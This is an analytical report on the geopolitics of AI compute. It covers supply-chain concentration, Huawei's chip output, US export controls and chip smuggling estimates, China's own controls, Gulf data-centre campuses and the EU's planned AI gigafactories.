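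| Advanced packaging | Firm | 90% (TSMC) | 0.81 |
| EUV lithography | Firm | 100% (ASML) | 1.00 |
| Rare-earth processing | Country | 90% (China) | 0.81 |
| Graphite processing | Country | 93% (China) | 0.86 |
| Gallium production | Country | 99% (China) | 0.98 |

Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises upstream, towards the raw inputs, where antitrust authorities can do little because the suppliers are foreign companies or states. But the table exaggerates the rise because it counts firms at the top and countries at the bottom. Counting developers of frontier models by country raises the index for models to about 0.55, because most are from the United States or China. Counting by country throughout would still show a much smaller rise. The clearest evidence for the pattern is in the rows that count firms, where the index goes from 0.11 for models to 1 for EUV machines.

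A high index does not mean that a supplier can make AI much more expensive. Akimitsu shows this with an input's share of the product's cost:

θ = (price of the input × quantity used) / cost of the product

If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises that cost by about θ%. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, a tenfold rise in its price would raise the chip's cost by less than 1%. But without gallium, the factory could not make the chip at all. A government that controls such a chokepoint therefore gains little from raising prices and much more from threatening to stop supply.

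The index also does not measure how long it would take to develop a substitute. Gallium and EUV machines score almost the same, but gallium is a by-product of processing aluminium ore, and other countries used to produce it. Mineral refining is generally more concentrated than the deposits themselves, so Akimitsu argues that industrial policy could spread production out. Governments can fund refineries, but China is finding it much harder to create a second ASML.

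### What Huawei can build

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, so the total computing power of Huawei's would be less than 4% of Nvidia's (880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million). Even at the extremes of the estimate's uncertainty range, that figure reaches only 6%.

These figures leave out producers on both sides. Huawei makes roughly 80% of China's domestic AI compute, and Nvidia competes with Google, among others. Shipments of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 were more than twice Huawei's estimated output for the whole year.

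Memory is Huawei's main constraint in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of its 1.5 million chips will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 750,000 will use a slower type of memory, and the remaining 510,000 will use foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled before American controls took effect or smuggled in later. The stockpile will probably run out this year.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. It starts from forecasts that CXMT will raise the number of wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. It then assumes that Huawei gets 65% to 75% of the output, allows for defects, and adds five months to turn wafers into finished chips.

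The fall from 4% to 1% does not mean that Chinese production is shrinking. The 4% figure includes chips with foreign or slower memory, which the 1% figure leaves out. If we count only chips with Chinese HBM in both years, Huawei's output doubles relative to Nvidia's, from about 0.5% to 1%. Epoch AI splits the gap into two factors, Nvidia's advantage in the amount of usable HBM and its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory:

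- 2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200
- 2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Memory supply becomes less of a problem for Huawei, but the gap between its chips and Nvidia's widens. Smuggling would not close that gap. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as it got from Chinese suppliers in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would still reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. The gap is narrower in memory bandwidth, which matters more for inference, but without smuggling Huawei would still have only about 3% of Nvidia's total in 2028.

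Other estimates for 2026 are similar. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that Huawei would make 1% to 2% as much as all American chip companies. It also reported that every Huawei AI chip known to have been taken apart contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so there was no direct proof that China had mass-produced an AI chip by itself.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger shows the scale it can reach with Ascend chips. Epoch AI tracks the site with satellite images in *Huawei Horinger*. It infers that a building is running when its cooling fans are turning, and estimates power from the cooling equipment. Workers began clearing land in October 2023. The first building was running by June 2025, and by August 2026 three buildings had about 81,000 H100-equivalents, only 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI projects 141,000 by early 2028.

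### More optimistic forecasts for China

*Escape Velocity*, a forecast by the technology research firm Futurum, predicts that China will stop depending on foreign suppliers much sooner. It expects this to happen in 2028 for HBM4-class memory and in 2027 to 2028 for AI processors, though it calls processors the hard part. It also reports that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose almost 14-fold between late 2023 and late 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion.

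Futurum's forecast conflicts less with Epoch AI's than it seems to, because Futurum forecasts when China will be able to make a type of component, while Epoch AI forecasts how much compute Huawei will produce. China could make its first HBM4-class memory in 2028 and still have only enough to match a few percent of Nvidia's output. Revenue is also a poor guide to China's relative position, because Nvidia is growing too.

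Rhodium Group compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. If Washington enforces strict controls, the ratio in 2030 is 17 to 1 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly and 5 to 1 if it does well. If Washington instead lets China rent American compute, those ratios fall to 5 to 1 and 3 to 1. Strict controls therefore matter much more if Chinese factories struggle. The optimistic case for Chinese chipmaking seems to need faster growth than Epoch AI thinks likely. Epoch AI calculates that even with an 18-fold increase in Chinese HBM wafers, Huawei would make only 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, while Nvidia would already be making nearly 100 million in 2028.

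The outlook after 2030 is much less certain. A contributor to *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, an online discussion of a Huawei paper, thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States then, because it might have its own EUV machines and fewer problems with power. Huawei also plans to stack one layer of processor circuits on another, starting with an Ascend chip due in 2030. This would fit more transistors into the same area without EUV. But a stack needs two good dies, and Epoch AI calculates that if 12% of large dies work, only about 1% of stacks will. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack denser dies in 2028.

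### China's electricity and minerals

China has several times the generating capacity of the United States, according to IFP. This helps it use inefficient chips. Horinger's 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents is about 2.1 kilowatts each, nearly twice the rate of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Even so, Huawei's entire 2026 output would need less than 2 gigawatts at Horinger's rate. Nvidia's 2026 output might need up to 25 gigawatts at OpenAI's rate, about a twentieth of average American electricity generation. However, many of those chips will go to other countries, and newer ones use less power for the same work. Electricity could therefore slow the United States, but China cannot turn its surplus into compute without more chips.

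Minerals give China a way to retaliate. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, reports that China has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. China also supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that the usual comparisons of the two countries make the United States look stronger than it is, and begins its own comparison with raw materials, components and energy.

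China has already used this leverage. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023, banned their sale to the United States in 2024, and later cut off rare earths and magnets. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Washington had to let Nvidia resume sales to China to get rare earth and magnet shipments moving again.

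China may not keep this leverage indefinitely. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* identifies another weak spot in the $5 billion specialty gas and chemical industry, on which the $1 trillion chip industry depends. It argues that American self-sufficiency is unrealistic, but that reserves, new capacity and pre-approved second suppliers could greatly reduce China's leverage. Those measures look easier than China's task of replacing EUV machines and advanced HBM.

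### If Taiwan's factories stopped

China could also limit American compute by force, since a war or blockade could stop exports from Taiwan. Chmura, an economic research firm, reports that 94% of American imports of graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia sells, came from Taiwan as of January 2026.

Such a shock would also hurt China. Epoch AI, in an October 2026 study by Daniel Carey, estimates that the Chinese economy is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the American one. Carey uses input–output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. A car contains chips, but so do the parts and factory machines that go into making it, and the tables make it possible to count these indirect purchases as well. If f lists what final customers buy and A lists the inputs each industry needs per dollar of output, the standard calculation of total production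 is:

x = f + Af + A²f + A³f + …

Here Af is what suppliers must produce, A²f is what their suppliers must produce, and so on. The chip industry's part of x is the amount of chip production the economy's spending requires. Epoch AI finds that every $1,000 of final spending requires $15.20 of chip production for China and $5.70 for the United States, which gives the ratio of 2.7. Carey then simulates how various shocks, including one to Taiwan, would affect prices.

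The ratio is a better guide to economic damage than to AI compute. It uses data from 2022, before most of the AI boom, and covers all chips, including those in phones and cars. It also includes chips from China's own factories, many of which might keep running during a war. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war would disrupt Chinese chip production less than Taiwan's, because Chinese production would be hard to stop without bombing the plants.

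The effects on deterrence are also mixed. Lawfare describes a "silicon shield", the idea that China will not attack Taiwan because it needs Taiwanese chips. Export controls may weaken that shield, since China has less to lose if it already cannot buy the most advanced chips. But Carey's estimate suggests that China would still lose a lot from a shortage of ordinary chips.

Losing Taiwan would stop most of the growth in American AI compute, while China would keep a small domestic supply of chips. At Huawei's 2026 production rate, China would still need more than a decade to make up even the American lead at the end of 2025, which was roughly 12 million H100-equivalents. Many of the chips on both sides would have worn out by then.

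## What have export controls done to who can build advanced AI?

American export law is the main limit on Chinese compute, short of a war. The US government has changed it almost every year since 2022, often because Chinese companies had found a way around the previous version. Chinese developers have far fewer chips than they would like to buy, but several still build models close to the frontier.

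### The rules up to May 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. Earlier controls had applied to chipmaking machines or to individual companies such as Huawei. The new rule required sellers to get a licence to export any chip above certain performance limits to China. It also covered supplies for Chinese supercomputers and advanced chip factories.

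Nvidia responded by designing the A800 and H800 for China, versions of its best chips with slower connections to other chips, which kept them inside the limits. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the limits to cover these chips, effective 17 November 2023. It also required sellers to get a licence to ship AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself was elsewhere.

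Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for them in April 2025. The US government lifted that restriction in July, but the Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip.

The most ambitious American rule was never enforced. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required licences for AI chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries, and it added controls on the parameters of some trained models. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) inferred that one aim was to concentrate the compute for training large frontier models in the United States and trusted partner countries. Exporters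 had until 15 May to comply with most of the changes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. American companies were among the rule's opponents, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of the later rules, notes protests from both industry and allied governments.

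In December 2025, President Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy Nvidia's H200 if the US government received 25% of the revenue. BIS put this into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Until then, its default had been to refuse licences for such chips. It now considers applications case by case if the chip is no more powerful than the H200 and its equivalents.

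The law firm Baker McKenzie lists the conditions. A chip's total processing performance (TPP) must be below 21,000. TPP is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. By Nvidia's specifications, the H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and the newer B200 about 36,000, so only the H200 qualifies. For each product, the processing power sold to China can be at most half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States, and the sales must not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips before they leave the country. Chips made in Taiwan therefore have to enter the United States on their way to China, and they incur a 25% tariff when they do. BIS will still normally refuse permission to ship the same chips to China from a third country.

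On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that Chinese-owned companies abroad, such as a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, still needed a licence to receive new AI chips. Exporters had asked whether this 2023 requirement still applied, because the AI Diffusion Rule had absorbed it and BIS had stopped enforcing that rule. Data centres that already had chips could keep using them until further notice.

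### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company could avoid all these rules by renting chips from a foreign owner. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a January 2009 opinion, confirmed in 2014, in which BIS said that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export rules. By Pilz and Khan's ratios, the gap gives Chinese companies additional compute equal to at least a third of the amount in China.

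BIS narrowed the gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued on 16 November and effective three days later. The rule requires a licence to ship AI chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if the seller knows that the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of compute to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. A data centre that later takes on such a customer also needs a licence. Data centres that already had such a customer when the rule came out have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing access to future chips. The rule does not forbid renting as such.

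The threshold for a significant volume is a total TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. The data centre in Norway that provides more than 2,000 B200s to a subsidiary of ByteDance is at least six times the limit. It would need a licence unless ByteDance used the chips only for commercial recommender systems, such as the one that chooses videos on TikTok. BIS exempted these systems because it does not consider them the same kind of security threat.

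A Chinese developer could still rent a few hundred chips at each of many sites. This would help little with a large training run, because the chips would need to work together and BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network. It would help more with inference, since small clusters can each run copies of a model separately. The rule is therefore likely to restrict building frontier models more than using them.

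Another gap, which Nanos and colleagues point out, is that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The November rule applies to chips that leave the country or change hands outside it. This gap may matter less than it seems, because the US government could cut off a data centre on its own soil more easily than one in Norway. Nanos and colleagues also expect legislation from Congress, including the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026.

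The November rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of smuggling there unusually high. American companies operating in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The exemption reinforces American ownership of compute abroad, because an American hyperscaler can expand in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor would need.

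Within weeks, according to press reports that Nanos and colleagues cite, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, data centre operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips, and banks suspended loans for related projects.

### How many chips smugglers brought in

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, about as much compute as xAI had at the end of 2025. At the top of Epoch's range, 1.6 million, smuggled chips would make up most of China's compute.

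Epoch AI made two estimates to get these numbers. Smugglers have to divert chips from the legal supply chain and then find buyers in China, so researchers can count either the chips that go missing or the chips that dealers sell.

The first estimate starts from indictments and investigative reporting, which together allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents disappeared. Two cases make up nine-tenths of this. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. In the other, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, partly because researchers have estimated detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. If every allegation were true, that rate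 would imply a total of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median from this method is 530,000 because it allows for false allegations and for chips that never reached China.

The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. With an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, the median is 700,000 chips. The final figure is an average of the two estimates, weighted toward the first.

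The two methods give similar answers, which is somewhat reassuring, but both ranges are so wide that they would overlap even if one method were badly wrong. The detection rate is the weakest part, because nobody has measured it directly and Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

Trade statistics provide a separate check. Nanos and colleagues report that China records 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan records in server exports to China. The figures differ because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them. If a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, China counts it as an import from Taiwan, and Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia. Many ordinary servers take such routes legally, so the gap alone doesn't prove smuggling. But the servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia are worth $350,000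 to $450,000 on average, and only AI servers cost that much.

Nanos and colleagues estimate that 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips are in China. If those chips deliver as much performance per watt as OpenAI's, they are equivalent to about 1.3 million H100s. That is twice Epoch AI's median estimate, but it also covers most of 2026.

Smuggling on this scale depends on how hard the US government tries to stop it, and its departments have disagreed. According to reports that Rhodium Group summarises, the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS, and it put off blacklisting the company for months despite pressure from the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. It blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November 2026. BIS had announced the remote access rule a week earlier. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*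 (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The disagreement over smuggling is evidence against an assumption in the argument for claim A, that the country with the chips acts as one.

### What looser or stricter controls would do by 2030

Rhodium Group's ratios for 2030 divide the compute in the United States by the compute available to Chinese companies in any country. Rhodium calculated them for two scenarios of American policy. In the first, President Trump makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent American compute through the US hyperscalers. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access, stop most smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences.

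| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If the American total is the same in both scenarios, strict enforcement leaves Chinese companies with about 40% less compute in 2027 than the deals would. By 2030, the effect depends on Chinese factories. The reason is easier to see with the ratios turned around, so that they show Chinese compute for every 100 units in the United States:

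| American policy | 2030, slow production | 2030, fast production |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 20 | 33 |
| Strict enforcement | 6 | 20 |

Fast chip production in China adds 13 or 14 units of compute, whether or not Chinese companies can also rent and import chips. This increases their compute by two-thirds if they can, and more than triples it if they can't, because the factories are then almost their only source of new chips. Access to American chips adds about as much, roughly 14 units by 2030.

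Epoch AI's forecasts for Huawei are closer to the slow-production case. Rhodium Group thinks American policy will most likely fall between the two scenarios, partly because the US government fears Chinese retaliation.

The outcomes in Rhodium Group's table seem to range from a China that would struggle to stay near the frontier, and so to be a pole, to one with enough compute for a frontier developer. OpenAI had about 12% of the American total at the end of 2025. At a ratio of 17 to 1, all the compute available to Chinese companies would be about 6% of the American total, so a single project that used all of it would have only half of OpenAI's share. At 5 to 1, such a project would have well over OpenAI's share, and China could support one developer of OpenAI's size without pooling all its compute. American developers' shares will probably have grown by 2030, so these comparisons somewhat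 overstate China's position.

### Do controls make China self-reliant faster?

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, is the best-known opponent of tight controls. He and other critics argue that controls push China to build its own chip industry sooner, and that the United States would do better to keep China dependent on American compute. Nvidia would profit heavily from sales to China, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* reaches a similar conclusion without Nvidia's financial interest. It accepts that the controls delayed China, but argues that Chinese companies learned to make progress with less hardware and are building an industry that the West can't influence.

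Supporters reply that China is falling further behind in chips. In a piece published by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, David Feith says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. He attributes much of this to the controls. That is plausible, since the controls cut Huawei off from TSMC's factories and the best memory, although Nvidia would have kept improving its chips anyway. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the controls as one half of a strategy, with the other half being to expand compute in the United States and partner countries. On that view, the gap could grow even if China made rapid progress in chipmaking.

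Some of the best evidence that export controls hurt Chinese AI companies comes from the companies themselves. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that in November, Tencent said its next AI model would be late and development would slow. Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its earlier pace only in 2028. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, blames the chip controls for both. Models can be late for other reasons, so Tencent's delay alone is weak evidence. But Alibaba is in effect telling investors that it will grow more slowly in a booming market, which suggests that it is short of something it needs.

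Even Chinese state media carry similar assessments. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) quotes the telecoms expert Xiang Ligang as saying that the gap between the best American and Chinese models "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters cost so much. Xiang expects China to compete on cheap, widely available AI instead. The admission is more credible because it appeared in Global Times, a state newspaper that usually stresses Chinese progress.

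Tao also reports evidence that China is becoming more self-reliant. Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, so companies that planned to use them for inference have to change their plans. Huawei and Cambricon chips can already do much of that work. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC also increased its capacity by about 10% in the year to September 2026, but that figure covers all kinds of chips, most of them much simpler than AI processors, and AI compute worldwide is growing faster.

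Investors seem to believe that tighter export controls would hurt Chinese AI developers and help Chinese chipmakers. When Huang briefly resigned from Nvidia in November 2026, they expected tighter controls, because he had been a prominent opponent of them. China Money Network's *China AI Stocks Slide as Nvidia Upheaval Revives US Chip Fears* (2026) reports that shares in the AI developers Z.ai and MiniMax came under heavy selling the next day, while the chipmaker Cambricon rose 1.2% and was heading for a 22% gain over the week. Tighter controls can have both effects, since a shortage of Nvidia chips hurts the companies that use them and helps those that sell substitutes.

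More demand for Chinese chips helps China catch up only if its factories can make more of them. Huawei is already short of high-bandwidth memory, and SMIC can't buy EUV lithography machines, the most advanced kind. Extra orders give both companies money and a reason to invest, but that investment won't quickly produce an EUV machine. US controls on finished chips increase demand for Huawei's products, while controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many it can supply. Together they leave more customers waiting for about the same number of chips. The research firm Gavekal Dragonomics expects that stricter controls on both could arrive as early as the end of 2026, according to China Money Network.

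Huang's argument also assumes that China would stay dependent on American chips if it could buy them, but Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 after Washington allowed them again. Rhodium Group expects Beijing to keep pursuing self-reliance even if American policy remains muddled. Controls may well have started that effort or made it more urgent, but relaxing them now would not necessarily end it.

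Rhodium Group's scenarios give a rough idea of what happens if Huang is right. If strict controls cause fast Chinese production and deals cause slow production, the ratio in 2030 is 5 to 1 under either policy. If American policy has no effect on Chinese production, strict controls leave a wider gap than deals do, at 17 to 1 instead of 5 to 1 if production is slow, or 5 to 1 instead of 3 to 1 if it is fast. So on these figures, strict controls don't backfire by 2030 even if Huang is completely right about their effect on Chinese factories.

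But the two 5-to-1 outcomes differ greatly in how much China depends on the United States. With strict controls and fast production, China makes most of its new chips, and the United States has little left to withhold. With deals and slow production, about 70% of Chinese companies' compute comes from sources that strict controls would have closed, much of it rented from American companies, and they could lose most of their compute if Washington reversed its policy. A pole has to be able to build frontier AI without another actor's permission, so China clearly qualifies only in the first outcome. Huang's policy might keep China from becoming an independent pole while giving it more compute in the meantime. A self-reliant China would also be better placed to narrow the gap after 2030, because it would have the factories.

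### China's own export controls

China has also begun to restrict exports of AI, although it has few chips that others want. On 16 October 2026, the government published a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of 14 technologies and restrict 26 others, which companies could still export if they followed the rules. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, central government work or critical infrastructure. The draft also mentions design methods for AI chips made of stacked or closely joined pieces of silicon.

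The effect on ordinary Chinese AI products would be small. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, or anything already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Licensing would be simpler for new open-source exports and for Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad. The public could comment until 15 November, but companies had to start registering certain technology transfers on the day the draft appeared.

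Chinese officials call the revision routine and say it is not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. But the government may want to go further. By July, it had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to a Reuters report that AsiaOne cites.

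The exemption for online access leaves foreign customers dependent on China, much as American rental deals would leave Chinese developers dependent on the United States. A foreign company that uses a Chinese model through a website needs the developer, and therefore Beijing, to keep allowing access. If the company downloads the model and runs it on its own chips, neither can switch it off. Chinese developers have already released many strong models for download and can't take them back, so the controls would affect other countries' independence mainly through models not yet released.

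## Can countries other than the US and China become independent builders?

A country that downloads a strong open-weight model still needs chips to run it, and it needs far more to build a frontier model of its own. Few countries outside the United States and China have many chips. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) put the European Union's share of the world's AI compute below 5% in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Europe's large, publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than a single Indiana site that Amazon built for Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known large AI clusters.

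Governments are now competing for data centres. India offers foreign operators a twenty-year tax holiday, and Britain offers cheaper electricity and faster planning approval. But a country can host a data centre without controlling it. Control means deciding who uses the chips and being able to keep them running even if someone else objects.

### Who can switch off a data centre

A data centre depends on several things that different parties can withhold:

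| What it needs | Who can withhold it | When the loss hurts |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | The US government, through export licences | Over a few years, as the old chips fall behind |
| Day-to-day operation | The cloud company or its home government | At once |
| Updates to the chips' software | The chip designer or its home government | Gradually, since old versions keep working |
| A closed AI model | The developer or its home government | At once if the model runs remotely, gradually if a copy runs on site |
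| Electricity and permission to operate | The host government | At once |

The host country holds only the power in the last row, which is mainly a power to stop others. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) could deny OpenAI the use of chips on its territory by cutting their electricity, but to use that compute itself, it would have to seize the chips and run them with its own engineers. Washington would then almost certainly stop licensing new ones. At the growth rate in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, a country with 5% of the world's compute and no new chips would see its share fall to about 1% in two years.

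Phillips-Robins and colleagues still think hosting is valuable. A host can tax the operator and insist on local partners or on keeping data in the country. They compare large hosts to the members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, and argue that even a single-digit percentage of world compute would give a country influence if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline. The comparison is imperfect because computing capacity is easier to relocate than an oil field. Chips make up about 80% of the upfront cost of an AI data centre, and operators replace them every three to six years, so a company that no longer trusted its host could put the next generation of chips somewhere else.

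### The Gulf campuses

The largest project outside the United States and China is in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5-gigawatt campus, beginning with 1 gigawatt, under a technology agreement between the two governments. The Emirati AI company G42 leads a consortium with American partners. Its subsidiary Khazna is constructing the buildings, and the first gigawatt is for Stargate UAE, an OpenAI project. The land, buildings and electricity are Emirati, while the chips and the best-known user are American.

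Nineteen months after the announcement, the campus is still small. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that Khazna has finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, or 4% of the plan, and is starting pre-operation tests. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) adds that Khazna is about to deliver a 100-megawatt AI data centre in Ajman, another emirate.

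If the chips are about as efficient as those OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, 200 megawatts will power nearly 200,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI served about a billion users with half of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so the first two buildings could serve around 200 million people, many times the population of the UAE. They could also train a large model, but they would have only about a sixth of Colossus 2's capacity. The full first gigawatt would be much closer to Colossus 2, and the 5-gigawatt campus could give a frontier developer more than twice the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

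Building the rest has become riskier since war broke out between the United States and Iran. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain, and it has threatened Stargate UAE. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the UAE is replacing the single campus with smaller, fortified sites spread over a wider area. That would make the project harder to destroy but less suitable for large training runs.

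Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled how the war might affect investors' returns by comparing a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. Before they accounted for the war, the UAE ranked first. If the war delays construction by six months, raises building costs by 10% and adds insurance premiums, the UAE falls slightly behind the United States. A longer war, with a year's delay and higher costs, puts it sixth, 7.8% behind. These scenarios are guesses about an unpredictable war, but investors might still want the project even in the pessimistic one.

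Electricity could also limit the campus. At full size, it could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

Saudi Arabia's plans are at least as large. *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a report in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, describes plans by the state-backed company Humain for more than 6 gigawatts of data center capacity. Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, which would pay for only a small fraction of that capacity. The report also notes that the Gulf projects depend on foreign partners, including OpenAI.

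Gulf states may gain more influence by investing in AI companies than by hosting data centers. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, writes that funds in the region were discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A minority shareholder can't control OpenAI, but OpenAI would have reason to keep an important investor happy. The UAE still isn't a pole, because it could not stay at the frontier if the US stopped licensing chips and OpenAI left.

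### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union wants more control than the Gulf states have but has built much less. In July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories", large data centres that European companies, researchers and public bodies could use. The *Tender Specifications* (2026) from EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing agency, require at least 75,000 H100-equivalents for a medium-sized gigafactory and 100,000 for a large one. The most powerful existing site in the EU's programme, the German supercomputer JUPITER, has about 24,000.

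The tender requires less computing power per gigafactory than the 100,000 latest-generation chips often cited in press reports would provide. By Nvidia's specifications, about 44,000 B200s would provide 100,000 H100-equivalents. If the EU builds four medium and three large gigafactories at the minimum sizes, they will have 600,000 H100-equivalents in total, roughly half of what Colossus 2 already had in 2026.

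A single large gigafactory would have about as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2023. That is enough to train a serious model, and with better algorithms a European developer would get much more out of it than OpenAI did then. But a company would need more compute to train frontier models, run all the experiments behind them and serve a continent, and it would get only part of a site's compute because each site will have many tenants.

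As of early December 2026, the EU had not chosen any winners for its AI gigafactories. The deadline for bids was originally 12 November. It is now 30 December for the large gigafactories, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026), and 4 February 2027 for the medium ones. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) says the second delay was because member states needed more time to get their contributions through national budgets.

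Construction should begin in 2027. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reports that each site must start operating within 18 months of signing its contract. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target. The sites can open at much less than their full size, with 25,000 H100-equivalents for a medium gigafactory and 40,000 for a large one. At those sizes, all seven would have 220,000 in total. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about that many in December 2025, six months after its first chips arrived.

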